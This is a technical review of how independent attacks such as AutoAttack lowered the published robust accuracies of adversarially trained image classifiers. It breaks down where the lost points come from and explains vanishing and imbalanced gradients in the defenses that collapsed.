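| Collapsed | Kernel-based mapping | MNIST, 0.3 | 64.25 | 0.00 | 64.25 |

The 13 networks with drops above 10 points came from ten papers, eight of which had passed peer review at a leading conference. The six networks for the Euclidean norm had smaller drops, between 0.09 and 6.79 points.

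Many of the defenses that AutoAttack broke also had high clean accuracy. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at radius 8/255, seven classified more than 89.9% of clean images correctly. The developers of five of these had also reported robust accuracies above 57%, which suggested that a network could be both far more robust than the one Mądry and colleagues trained and more accurate on clean images. Under AutoAttack, none of the seven had a robust accuracy above 37%. The network trained with unlabeled images came closest to combining high clean and robust accuracy, with 89.69% on clean images and 59.53% under attack.

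The randomized defenses did worse as a group. Croce and Hein tested six such classifiers on CIFAR-10, three of them at two radii, and AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy in all nine cases, by more than 10 points in seven. The smallest drop at radius 8/255, from 51.48% to 45.56%, was for an ensemble of networks with added noise. The largest, from 47.6% to 9.92%, was for a classifier that also models what natural images look like. The 47.6% figure is uncertain because the developers' paper only plotted robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein extrapolated the number from tables in a later version.

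### What the name "adversarial training" predicts

The label "adversarial training" does not neatly separate the defenses that held up from those that collapsed. Three of the four collapsed networks in the table came from methods that their developers also called adversarial training in their papers' titles: "feature scattering-based adversarial training", "adversarial interpolation training" and "bilateral adversarial training". All three methods train on deliberately altered images, as the standard recipe does, but they do not produce those images with multi-step PGD on the cross-entropy loss.

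Adding adversarial training to other defenses gave mixed results too. One team replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with its own. Its network without adversarial training fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. A second network, with adversarial training, fell from 55.0% to 43.48%, a little below the plain network of Mądry and colleagues, although the team's network was also much smaller. A defense that randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image kept 26.3% with adversarial training and 18.2% without it. Croce and Hein tested a third defense, an ensemble whose members are trained to make different mistakes, at the smaller radius of 0.02, and it kept no more than about 1% with or without adversarial training.

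Two networks trained with a penalty on the curvature of the loss surface, instead of on attacked images, lost only 2.9 and 2.6 points of their reported robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Their reported figures, 41.4% and 36.3%, were lower than the Mądry network's, but about as reliable as those for standard adversarial training.

### How the ranking changed

Among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks evaluated at radius 8/255, adversarial interpolation ranks first on the robust accuracy reported by developers, and one of two bilaterally trained networks ranks second. Under AutoAttack, they rank 17th and 22nd. The Mądry network, published in 2017, rises from 17th to 10th. Several later defenses reported as improvements on it are less robust under AutoAttack.

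The order changed far less among the 16 networks that lost fewer than ten points. Ranked only against each other, none of them moves more than three places. Researchers who had compared these networks by their published figures would have got most of the comparisons right, provided they had left out the defenses whose accuracy collapsed, but in early 2020 they had no reliable way to identify those defenses.

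The new order also favoured a fairly plain method. Only three networks finished above the early-stopped one, and all three had used more data than CIFAR-10's own labelled training set. Its 53.42% is slightly above TRADES at 53.08%, which Croce and Hein tested at a marginally smaller radius. The early-stopped network was twice as wide as the TRADES network, so this is no clean comparison of the training methods. But Rice and colleagues had made the same point under PGD with their own experiments: stopped at the right moment, standard adversarial training reached 56.8% on CIFAR-10, against the 56.6% published for TRADES. They argued that almost all the apparent progress since the original recipe could be matched by stopping early. (The leading CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench had reached about 70% by April 2026, well above the 59.53% at the top in 2020.)

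### Unlike baselines

The drop in robust accuracy depends on both the developers' original evaluation and Croce and Hein's, and Croce and Hein controlled only their own. The developers had used attacks of very different strength, and some had tested on only part of the test set. A large drop can therefore mean that the network had weaknesses that PGD couldn't find, or only that its developers hadn't run PGD for long enough.

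For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the size of the drop in accuracy under AutoAttack depends on the baseline. The team had released the network for a public contest, and the *cifar10 challenge* page lists its accuracy under various attacks. Croce and Hein used 47.04% as the baseline, the accuracy under a single run of 20-step PGD on cross-entropy. Gowal and colleagues instead quoted 45.21%, the accuracy under the same attack with ten random restarts. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 44.04%, which is 3.00 points below the first baseline and 1.17 below the second. Repeating the original attack from other starting points therefore accounts for more than half of the 3.00-point drop.

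AutoAttack revealed no new weakness in this network. In 2019, Gowal and colleagues had already reduced its robust accuracy to 44.03% with their MultiTargeted attack. They had also reduced that of TRADES to 53.05%, close to the 53.08% AutoAttack later found. The agreement is reassuring because different teams ran these attacks with different code, but the attacks are not fully independent, since both target each wrong class in turn.

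On MNIST, AutoAttack lowered the Mądry network's robust accuracy from the reported 89.62% to 88.50%. The reported figure came from an already demanding test, 100-step PGD with 50 restarts. Gowal and colleagues had already reached a lower figure, 88.18%, by pooling several attacks, one of which ran 1,000 steps from each of 1,800 starting points. AutoAttack therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 32 of the 10,000 test images, a small error given that it used roughly a thousandth of the computation.

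Measuring accuracy on a subset of images adds noise. If developers measured an accuracy near 50% on 1,000 images, chance alone could have moved their figure by about three points in either direction, as much as a typical drop among the surviving networks. AutoAttack's ImageNet figures are subject to the same noise. Chance would raise figures as often as it lowered them, so it cannot explain why 48 of 49 networks came out lower. But it does make a single drop of two or three points less certain, especially when comparing it with another drop.

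A fairer comparison uses the same baseline attack for every network, and the PGD runs that Croce and Hein compared with Auto-PGD make this possible. Measured from the cross-entropy run with momentum and a step size of $\epsilon/4$, AutoAttack lowers accuracy by a further 0.8 to 3.8 points for the seven networks in the table's first two groups, and by 20 to 42 points for the four collapsed networks. The seven look slightly better than they did when measured from their developers' own baselines, and the gap between them and the collapsed networks remains wide.

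This comparison also shows that some developers' overestimates were not due to carelessness. Ordinary PGD left accuracy at 66.5% for feature scattering, 71.5% for adversarial interpolation and 69.1% for the bilaterally trained network. These figures are all higher than the ones the developers had published, so a longer run of the usual attack would not have exposed the problem.

Ordinary PGD reduced the kernel-based defense's robust accuracy from the reported 64.25% to 20.3%, so more than two thirds of its fall to 0%, the largest drop in the survey, required no new attack. It was one of the three networks that Croce and Hein had to retrain, and the re-test cannot establish whether the original evaluation was weak or the retrained copy was worse than the original network. The 0% result is therefore solid evidence about the copy but weaker evidence about the network in the paper.

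### Which weights did the Rice figures describe?

The largest drop outside the collapsed group was 9.15 points, for a network that Rice and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes. They had reported robust accuracy of 28.1%, and the AutoAttack evaluation found 18.95%. There is some reason to think the two figures describe different weights. If they describe the same weights, the loss is serious for a network trained with plain PGD.

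They studied an effect they named robust overfitting. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first large cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight update) and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. In the CIFAR-10 run that replicated the work of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% and ended at 48.6%. They therefore report two figures for each network, one for the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and one averaged over the last five passes through the data.

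The CIFAR-100 network's accuracy under 10-step PGD was 28.1% at the best checkpoint and 21.4% with the final weights. Croce and Hein measured about 20.5% accuracy with a longer PGD attack. That is 7.6 points below the best checkpoint but only 0.9 below the final weights, whereas the same attack came within 1.2 points of the reported figure on the early-stopped CIFAR-10 network. A Euclidean-norm network from the same paper shows the pattern again, with 71.6% at the best checkpoint, 68.9% with the final weights, and 68.6% under one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks.

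If Croce and Hein attacked the final weights in both cases, they compared the results with the wrong baseline. The correct drops would be unremarkable, at about 2.5 points instead of 9.15 on CIFAR-100 and 1.2 instead of 3.92 for the Euclidean network.

However, the notes to the team's code repository, *robust overfitting* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), describe the released weights for both networks as the best checkpoints. The notes could be wrong about the files, or the best checkpoints could have been unusually weak against longer attacks. Settling the question would require a new attack on both sets of weights. Until then, the 9.15-point drop is poor evidence for or against adversarial training.

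Early stopping also makes reported figures slightly too high. Rice and colleagues chose the checkpoint that did best on the test images and reported its accuracy on those same images. In their training logs, robust accuracy moves by more than a point between some successive epochs, so the highest value is partly luck. Choosing the checkpoint on separate validation images would remove this bias. It is probably less than a point or two, but most of the drops in question are only a few points.

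### The Tsinghua benchmark

In a second large comparison, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) ran 15 attacks against 16 classifiers, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. They used the developers' public code and weights, and deliberately included several defenses that others had already broken. The attacks ranged from those with full access to the network to those that used only its predicted label. Where a defense hid or randomized its gradients, they used an approximate or averaged gradient instead.

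They objected mainly that earlier evaluations gave too little information by reporting a single accuracy at a single radius. For each network and attack, they drew one curve of accuracy as the radius grows and another of accuracy as the attacker gets more iterations or queries. For attacks that work at a fixed radius, they used binary search to find the smallest radius at which the attack succeeded on each image.

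The two studies share three defenses and agree on all of them: the Mądry network, TRADES and the ensemble whose members make different mistakes. Dong and colleagues found the adversarially trained networks to be the most robust, with TRADES ahead of the Mądry network at the usual radius, and the ensemble close to zero under the best attack. At radius 8/255, their strongest attacks left the Mądry network with 48.3% accuracy and TRADES with 55.8%. Both figures are roughly three or four points higher than AutoAttack's, so a researcher relying on these attacks would have overestimated the robustness of both networks.

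The ensemble and the Mądry network both kept 56.0% accuracy under a single-step gradient attack. Under a multi-step gradient attack, the Mądry network kept 48.3% and the ensemble 12.2%. An attack that uses only the network's output scores to estimate where adversarial images are likely to lie left the ensemble at 2.4% and the Mądry network at 48.6%.

The ImageNet results also favour adversarial training, but they provide little evidence about its refinements. The best of the eight networks combined PGD training with extra layers meant to remove noise from the internal features, and none of the others was the same network without those layers. Gowal and colleagues had compared the network with and without the layers in 2019. They found that the layers seemed to help under regular PGD, but the two versions were about equally robust when the attack targeted each likely wrong class.

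The curves also show that the order of two defenses can change with the perturbation radius, which a single-radius survey cannot show. Under gradient attacks on CIFAR-10, TRADES was more accurate than the Mądry network at a radius of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. This does not contradict the AutoAttack ranking, because both radii are larger than the 8/255 (about 0.031) for which the networks were built. But it does mean that a ranking of two adversarially trained networks holds only for the radius at which it was measured, and Dong and colleagues advise against calling one defense more robust than another based on a single radius.

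## Where the few lost points come from

AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy of the standard adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by three to six points. The developers' attacks had missed adversarial images that AutoAttack found, either because the search was poor (too few steps or restarts, or an unsuitable loss) or because the networks' gradients misdirected it. Croce and Hein published each attack's result on each network, so readers can estimate how many points of the drop came from each improvement in the search.

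### Dividing the drop

The Mądry network for CIFAR-10 had a published robust accuracy of 47.04%. The best of Croce and Hein's six versions of ordinary PGD on cross-entropy left 44.81%. Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss left 44.28%. AutoAttack as a whole left 44.04%. The drop therefore divides into three parts:

$$\underbrace{47.04-44.81}_{\text{better PGD}} + \underbrace{44.81-44.28}_{\text{targeted DLR}} + \underbrace{44.28-44.04}_{\text{pooling}} = 2.23+0.53+0.24 = 3.00$$

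The same calculation for four other networks gives a different balance. The two accuracy columns are in percent and the rest in points.

| Network | Accuracy, best PGD on cross-entropy | Accuracy, targeted DLR | Better PGD | Targeted DLR | Pooling | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.81 | 44.28 | 2.23 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 3.00 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.21 | 53.10 | 1.22 | 2.11 | 0.02 | 3.35 |
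| Engstrom, CIFAR-10 | 51.85 | 49.32 | 1.44 | 2.53 | 0.07 | 4.04 |
| Early-stopped, CIFAR-10 | 56.78 | 53.43 | 1.22 | 3.35 | 0.01 | 4.58 |
| Engstrom, ImageNet | 31.4 | 27.7 | 1.98 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 5.78 |

Better PGD accounts for three quarters of the Mądry network's drop because the network's baseline was a single 20-step run. According to the *cifar10 challenge* figures, ten restarts alone account for 1.83 of the 2.23 points. On the other four networks, switching to targeted DLR accounts for more than 60% of the drop.

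The figures for better PGD are the least certain. The published figure for the early-stopped network is a whole number, 58%, so rounding could explain up to half a point of its 1.22 lost points. The published ImageNet figure may come from different images than the 1,000 that Croce and Hein attacked. The figures for targeted DLR and pooling come from comparing attacks on the same images, so they avoid both problems.

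The division of lost points among the attacks also depends on their order, because they mostly break the same images. The order used here is the one in which an evaluator would probably add them to improve a weak test. If targeted DLR came first on the Mądry network, it would account for 2.76 points, leaving only 0.24 for all the other attacks, including PGD on cross-entropy.

Moving from ordinary PGD on cross-entropy to targeted DLR changes the step rule and the loss, and adds targets. Croce and Hein also ran Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and on untargeted DLR, so the effects can be separated. In this table, a negative number means the change weakened the attack.

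| Network | Auto-PGD's step rule | Cross-entropy to DLR | Adding targets | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | −1.47 | 1.75 | 0.53 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 2.11 |
| Engstrom, CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | −1.13 | 3.33 | 2.53 |
| Early-stopped, CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 1.04 | 2.29 | 3.35 |
| Engstrom, ImageNet | 0.5 | −1.1 | 4.3 | 3.7 |

Untargeted DLR is a weaker attack than cross-entropy on three of the five networks, which evidently do not have the very large logits that DLR was designed to handle. Adding targets makes DLR stronger on all five networks, but the comparison slightly overstates the benefit because the targeted attack had nine runs per image and the untargeted attack had five.

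### Why a target helps

An untargeted attack can get stuck on a wrong class that never overtakes the true one, as in the one-dimensional example from Gowal and colleagues. To put figures on it, suppose the attacker can shift the input by any $\delta$ from −1 to 1, and the scores of the two wrong classes relative to the true class $y$ are

$$s_1 - s_y = -2 + 1.5\,\delta, \qquad s_2 - s_y = -2 - 2.5\,\delta$$

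The expression for class 1 peaks at −0.5, at $\delta = 1$, while the one for class 2 reaches +0.5 at $\delta = -1$. The margin loss is the larger of the two, so an untargeted run that starts at $\delta > 0$ ends at $\delta = 1$ and fails. Two untargeted runs from random starts succeed 75% of the time. Two targeted runs, one for each wrong class, always succeed, because the run aimed at class 2 moves toward $\delta = -1$ from any starting point.

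In a harsher version of the example, two random starts succeed only 25% of the time. Each start then has a 13% chance of success, so an attacker would need about 32 starts to succeed 99% of the time, while two targeted runs are still enough.

The MultiTargeted attack applies this idea to PGD. Each restart maximizes $L_t = s_t - s_y$ for a different wrong class $t$, and the attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, even one other than $t$. The attack uses Adam, an optimizer that scales each pixel's step according to its recent gradients. It cuts the step size to a tenth of its initial value halfway through the run and to a hundredth after three quarters.

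Gowal and colleagues also repeated the one-dimensional experiment a million times with random weights. When an adversarial input existed, PGD with two random starts found one 96.16% of the time. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were within reach, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was. A good defense leaves few wrong classes within the attacker's reach, so untargeted PGD is most likely to miss an adversarial image on the most robust networks.

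For linear models, they proved that targeting every wrong class always works. If the logits are linear functions of the image throughout the threat set, the set is convex, and there are $C$ classes, then $C-1$ targeted runs find an optimal attack. The proof rests on the fact that the order of two maximizations does not matter:

$$\max_{z \in S(x)} \; \max_{t \neq y}\, \big( s_t(z) - s_y(z) \big) \;=\; \max_{t \neq y} \; \max_{z \in S(x)}\, \big( s_t(z) - s_y(z) \big)$$

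The left side is the highest margin loss in the threat set, which is what the attacker wants to find. Each inner maximum on the right side concerns a single wrong class. The difference $s_t - s_y$ is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere, and gradient ascent reaches its maximum from any starting point. Under the maximum norm, the attack moves every pixel as far as allowed in the direction of the gradient's sign. The best of the $C-1$ results is then the best attack overall, so if it doesn't change the label, no adversarial example exists.

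Cross-entropy and the margin loss have no such guarantee. For a linear model, both are convex functions of the image, so their graphs are shaped like a valley. An attack that starts on one side climbs that side, even if the other side is higher.

### Does the theorem apply to real networks?

No deep network is exactly linear, and targeting can do worse than ordinary PGD when the theorem's conditions don't hold. Gowal and colleagues constructed an example with a non-convex threat set in which the margin loss is more likely than targeting to find the best attack, but shifting the input slightly reverses the result.

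They therefore measured how close to linear several adversarially trained networks are. For each logit and each of ten test images, they computed the gradient at a hundred random points in the threat set. They then calculated the singular values of the matrix of gradients, which show how many different directions the gradients take. If the logit were linear, all hundred gradients would be the same and only one singular value would be above zero. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the singular values were concentrated in a few directions, and Gowal and colleagues concluded that the networks behave almost linearly near the data. Ten images is a small sample, but other researchers had already observed the same tendency in adversarially trained networks. (Some training methods enforce it directly.)

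The attacks themselves provide better evidence. Gowal and colleagues gave PGD 180 restarts of 1,000 steps and MultiTargeted 20 restarts for each of the nine wrong classes, so both had the same budget. They tuned PGD by grid search and left MultiTargeted's settings fixed, which if anything favoured PGD. PGD reduced the Mądry network's accuracy to 44.51% and that of TRADES to 53.70%. MultiTargeted, with the margin loss added as a tenth objective, reduced them to 44.03% and 53.07%. Both figures are within 0.01 percentage points of AutoAttack's, which takes about a hundredth as many gradient steps.

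More computation did not make up for the lack of targets. With 500 steps per image, the best of Croce and Hein's ordinary PGD runs with any loss left accuracy at 44.81% on the Mądry network and 54.03% on TRADES. The other team's PGD test used 180,000 steps, and its accuracies were only about 0.3 points lower. On the four CIFAR-10 networks that Gowal and colleagues studied most closely, accuracy under PGD stopped falling as they added restarts. On all of them except the Mądry network, targeting just the two highest-scoring wrong classes was clearly better than PGD with the same amount of computation.

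Changing the loss partway through an attack can also recover some of the lost points. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD for 100 steps and switched losses halfway through. On all 25 robust networks they tested, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss beat either loss alone. The Engstrom CIFAR-10 network kept 52.24% accuracy under cross-entropy, 52.59% under the margin loss and 50.29% under the switch. Targeted DLR lowers accuracy to 49.32% with nine times as many steps, so the switch achieves about two thirds of targeted DLR's improvement over cross-entropy. Switching from the margin loss to DLR, which differs only in its denominator, made almost no difference. The switch from cross-entropy probably helps because a sufficiently different loss moves the search away from a point where it would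 otherwise have got stuck.

The same experiments also show that attacks using cross-entropy can overstate the robustness of adversarially trained networks. On two of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy was more than four points higher under attack with cross-entropy than with the margin loss (56.00% against 51.88%, and 66.67% against 60.40%).

### The MNIST exception

The pattern is reversed on MNIST. For the Mądry MNIST network, the drop of 1.12 points divides into −0.67 for PGD, −0.28 for targeted DLR and 2.07 for pooling. The PGD figure is negative because the developers had used 50 restarts and Croce and Hein used five. The DLR figure is negative because targeting weakened the attack. Across the nine MNIST networks in the survey, adding targets to Auto-PGD on DLR raised accuracy under attack on six, lowered it on two and left it unchanged on one, even though the targeted version had more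 runs.

Most of the gain from pooling came from the Square Attack, which left the Mądry network with 88.56% accuracy, while targeted DLR and Auto-PGD on cross-entropy both left 90.57%. It is a warning sign of gradient masking when an attack does better without gradients. On this network, though, a gradient-based attack could also find the adversarial images, if inefficiently, when it had enough starting points. Gowal and colleagues used PGD alone, with 1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps, and reduced accuracy to 88.21%, slightly below the Square Attack's result.

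Their linearity measurements suggest why. The gradients of the Mądry MNIST network point in many more directions within the threat set than those of the CIFAR-10 networks. The radius probably contributes, because at 0.3, almost ten times 8/255, the network would have to stay linear over a much larger region. Targeted runs can also get stuck on such an uneven loss surface, and dividing the restarts among nine target classes leaves few for the class where the attack could succeed.

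To test this explanation, Gowal and colleagues trained two more MNIST networks, one the same size as Mądry's and one much smaller. The smaller one was closer to linear. With 180 restarts in total, MultiTargeted reduced its accuracy to 73.56% and PGD to 74.13%. On the larger network, PGD was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 91.98%, compared with 92.96% for MultiTargeted. With nine times as many restarts, MultiTargeted reached 92.05%, almost level with PGD. Targets helped only where the network was close to linear, which fits the theorem, though three networks are too few to establish a rule.

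### Do more classes mean larger drops?

The three networks in the survey with more than ten classes and a maximum-norm threat model lost 5.08, 5.78 and 9.15 points, more than the typical surviving network. The number of classes could be a cause, since an untargeted attack has more wrong classes to get stuck on. The 9.15-point drop provides little support for this, because the published figure for that network, the CIFAR-100 network of Rice and colleagues, may describe different weights.

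The gap between ordinary PGD and targeted DLR is a better measure because it does not depend on the published figures. Three teams trained networks on both CIFAR-10 and a dataset with more classes, so the gap can be compared between the two datasets for each team. Hendrycks and colleagues pre-trained their networks on other images before adversarial training.

| Team | Dataset | Best PGD on cross-entropy (%) | Targeted DLR (%) | Gap (points) | Gap as a share of accuracy under PGD |
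|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | CIFAR-10 | 57.13 | 54.94 | 2.19 | 3.8% |
| Hendrycks | CIFAR-100 | 32.76 | 28.48 | 4.28 | 13.1% |
| Rice | CIFAR-10 | 56.78 | 53.43 | 3.35 | 5.9% |
| Rice | CIFAR-100 | 20.47 | 18.98 | 1.49 | 7.3% |
| Engstrom | CIFAR-10 | 51.85 | 49.32 | 2.53 | 4.9% |
| Engstrom | ImageNet | 31.4 | 27.7 | 3.7 | 11.8% |

The gap in percentage points grows with the number of classes in two pairs and shrinks in the third. As a share of the images still classified correctly under PGD, it grows in all three. The Hendrycks pair is the best-controlled comparison because both networks have the same architecture and were attacked at the same radius. The two Rice networks differ in size, and ImageNet differs from CIFAR-10 in image size and attack radius as well as in its classes.

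The larger sample of Antoniou and colleagues shows the same thing. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered accuracy further than the better single loss did, by an average of 1.05 points on 15 CIFAR-10 networks, 0.81 on six CIFAR-100 networks and 2.08 on four ImageNet networks. The reduction in points was smaller on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. As a share of the accuracy left by the better single loss, however, the reductions are about 1.8%, 2.8% and 6.7%. Ordinary PGD therefore seems to miss a larger fraction of the vulnerable images when there are more classes, though the datasets differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

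Sampling probably also inflated the ImageNet drop. On 5,000 images, Antoniou and colleagues measured 32.64% accuracy for the Engstrom network under 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy, only 0.74 points below the published figure. Croce and Hein's best PGD run, on 1,000 images, was 1.98 points below the published figure, but it used five restarts instead of one, which may account for some of the difference. However, AutoAttack's targeted runs cover only nine of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes, so its figure is probably a looser upper bound on robust accuracy there than on CIFAR-10.

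### More steps of the same attack

In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) added to TRADES a loss term that reuses adversarial images from the previous pass through the data. They attacked one of their CIFAR-10 networks at radius 8/255 with PGD, the usual attack, first increasing the number of steps and then the restarts. The attack quickly stopped succeeding on additional images.

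| Steps, one start | Robust accuracy (%) | Restarts, 40 steps each | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 52.23 | 1 | 52.23 |
| 200 | 52.13 | 5 | 51.94 |
| 500 | 52.10 | 10 | 51.86 |
| 1,000 | 52.10 | 20 | 51.82 |

Increasing the attack from 40 steps to 1,000 made the network misclassify only 13 more images out of 10,000, and the last 500 steps added none. Twenty restarts took less computation than a single 1,000-step run and produced 41 more misclassifications. Mahdi and colleagues took these plateaus as evidence that the network does not mask its gradients and that the attack had reached its full strength.

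The plateau shows that this attack had little left to find, but not that few adversarial images remained. The paper's main experiments compare PGD with AutoAttack on several ResNet-18 networks, a fairly small architecture. The usual attack, PGD on cross-entropy, run with 40 steps and five restarts, left the standard adversarially trained network with 48.17% accuracy, while the AutoAttack ensemble left it with 45.83%. For TRADES the figures were 51.72% and 48.84%, so the gap was more than two points on both networks. A single run of PGD on the margin loss closed much of the gap for TRADES, leaving 49.90% accuracy, but none of it for the standard network, leaving 48.36%. This matches the 2020 results, in which changing the loss without adding targets helped on TRADES but not on the Mądry network.

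### Search error or masked gradients?

Networks whose developers ran a strong test lost almost nothing under AutoAttack, which suggests that the lost points came from weak testing rather than from the networks themselves. Alayrac and colleagues reported 56.30% accuracy under attack for a network trained with additional unlabeled images. Croce and Hein's best ordinary PGD run on cross-entropy left 60.58%, so the original test must have been considerably stronger. AutoAttack lowered the reported figure by only 0.27 points. Similarly, the one network in the survey that lost no accuracy had a published figure of 52.81%, already 2.66 points below the result of ordinary PGD.

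Targeted DLR, the attack that found most of the missing adversarial images, also used the networks' own gradients. It broke all but one of the images that AutoAttack broke on the early-stopped network, and all but two on TRADES. On the Mądry network, 4,428 images survived targeted DLR, and the other three attacks together broke 24 of them. One of those three is Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, so it added at most 24 images there. Used alone, Square Attack left the Mądry network with 53.10% accuracy, almost nine points above targeted DLR. If the network's gradients hid many adversarial images, Square Attack should have found more of the ones that targeted DLR missed, unless it was too weak to find them.

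The lost points on these CIFAR-10 networks therefore come mostly from search error in the original tests, though the size of a drop is not enough to show this. Atzmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost only 2.95 points, about the same as the Mądry network, yet its cross-entropy gradients are almost useless to an attacker. PGD on the cross-entropy loss left 78.94% accuracy, barely below the 81.30% on clean images, while PGD on the margin loss left 40.21%. The drop was small only because Atzmon and colleagues had tested the network with an attack that avoided this problem and reported 43.17% accuracy.

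A network that Ding and colleagues trained to keep its decision boundaries far from the data falls in between, with a loss of 5.74 points. Adding targets to Auto-PGD on the DLR loss lowered its accuracy by 8.52 points, from 50.26% to 41.74%, compared with 0.94 to 3.33 points for the CIFAR-10 networks in the tables above. Untargeted attacks badly overestimated its robustness, but the targeted attack, which also uses gradients, found nearly all the adversarial images that AutoAttack found.

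## What went wrong in the defenses that collapsed

Thirteen networks in the 2020 survey lost more than 10 points under AutoAttack. On six of them, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy alone brought accuracy more than 10 points below the published figure. A network from Mustafa and colleagues, for example, had a reported robust accuracy of 32.32%, and this one attack left 8.16%. Most evaluations already used cross-entropy, so the original tests of these six networks were probably weak. (Two of the six were copies that Croce and Hein had retrained.)

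On the other seven defenses, the same attack left accuracy above the published figure or less than a point below it, but the full ensemble lowered accuracy by 11.5 to 40 points. In these networks, the cross-entropy gradient is an unreliable guide for the attack, either because it vanishes or because one part of it outweighs another.

### Vanishing gradients

The most extreme case is the method in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which trains without the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. It assigns each class a fixed centre and penalizes the squared distance between an image's internal features and the centre of its class. A network trained this way, without adversarial training, classified 93.52% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to 89.48% when using the cross-entropy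 loss and to 0.00% when using the targeted DLR loss.

Both attacks follow gradients of the same network within the same threat set, so the network did have gradients that lead to adversarial images. An attack can use them without targets, since ordinary PGD on the margin loss left only 0.53% robust accuracy. Training without the softmax does little to keep the logits small, so the cross-entropy gradient probably rounds to zero, as it does when all the logits are multiplied by 100.

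Six versions of PGD on cross-entropy left this network between 85.67% and 86.23% accurate, although the largest step was 20 times the smallest. This also suggests zero gradients, because a zero gradient leaves the image where it started, whatever the step size. On the CIFAR-10 network of Atzmon and colleagues, all six versions left accuracy at exactly 78.94%.

Croce and Hein used the Atzmon network to test this explanation. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, which changes none of its decisions, and ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy against each version. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved very little. Dividing the logits made the same attack far more effective. Adversarial images existed for the original network too, but the scale of its logits kept the attack from finding them. The network's drop in the survey was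 small only because its developers had already reported a figure close to AutoAttack's.

Rounding can spoil a gradient before it reaches zero. Single precision stores numbers just below 1 in steps of about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. If the true class's probability is 0.9999999, its weight in the gradient should be $10^{-7}$ in size, but it comes out about 19% too large. The runner-up's weight stays accurate, so the two no longer balance, and pixels where they nearly cancel can get the wrong sign. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, worked out which scale keeps such errors smallest. They divide the logits by $\Delta$, the lead of the highest logit over the second-highest, and multiply them by a constant $t$. With only two classes, the weight on the gradient of the lead is then

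$$\frac{t}{\Delta\,(1 + e^{t})}$$

This weight is largest at $t \approx 1.28$, where the relative effect of rounding is smallest. An earlier version of the loss used $t = 1$, chosen by experiment, which gives a weight within 4% of the maximum. Leaving the logits unscaled sets $t = \Delta$, and for a lead of 20 the weight is almost seven million times smaller than at the best scale. Yu and colleagues report that their rescaled cross-entropy is a stronger attack than the margin and DLR losses on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

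Vanishing gradients don't require a defense at all. *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a study of attacks on networks trained on voting datasets, found zero gradients in two kinds of network after training, often with predicted probabilities of exactly 1 and 0. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces the problem to floating-point arithmetic and gets around it with a modified DLR loss. (The original needs a third-highest logit, which a two-class network doesn't have.)

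### Imbalanced gradients

Floating-point errors cannot be the main problem in the network trained with adversarial interpolation. The network was still 66.7% accurate against ordinary PGD even when the attack used the margin loss, which has no exponentials to round to zero. Its accuracy against AutoAttack was 30 points lower.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proposes an explanation based on the two terms of the margin loss. An attack can raise the margin by raising the highest wrong-class logit, $s_{\max}$, or by lowering the true-class logit, $s_y$. The gradient of the loss is the sum of the gradients of $s_{\max}$ and $-s_y$. If these two gradients point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the attack follows the larger one, even when the smaller one leads to an adversarial image.

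Their example has a single number as input, starting at $x = 0$, and two classes, of which class 1 is correct. The attacker can move $x$ anywhere from −2 to 2. Suppose, for illustration, that a small move to the right lowers class 1's score at a rate of 3 and class 2's at a rate of 1. The margin, class 2's score minus class 1's, then rises at a rate of 2, so the attack moves right. But class 1's score levels off before it drops below class 2's, and the attack stops at $x = 2$ with the label still correct. To the left, class 1's score soon stops rising, while class 2's keeps climbing and eventually overtakes it. An attack that ignored class 1 and only raised class 2's score would have succeeded at $x = -2$.

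Targeting every wrong class would not help here, because there is only one. The failure also depends on the scores being curved. If they were straight lines, their rates of change would be the same everywhere, and moving right would be the best choice however unequal the two terms were.

To measure the imbalance in a real network, Ma and colleagues look only at pixels where the two gradients have opposite signs. They sort these pixels by which term is larger, then add up the absolute values of the margin's gradient $g_i$ in each set:

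$$r_1 = \sum_{i \in D_1} |g_i|, \qquad r_2 = \sum_{i \in D_2} |g_i|, \qquad \text{gradient imbalance ratio} = \max\!\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)$$

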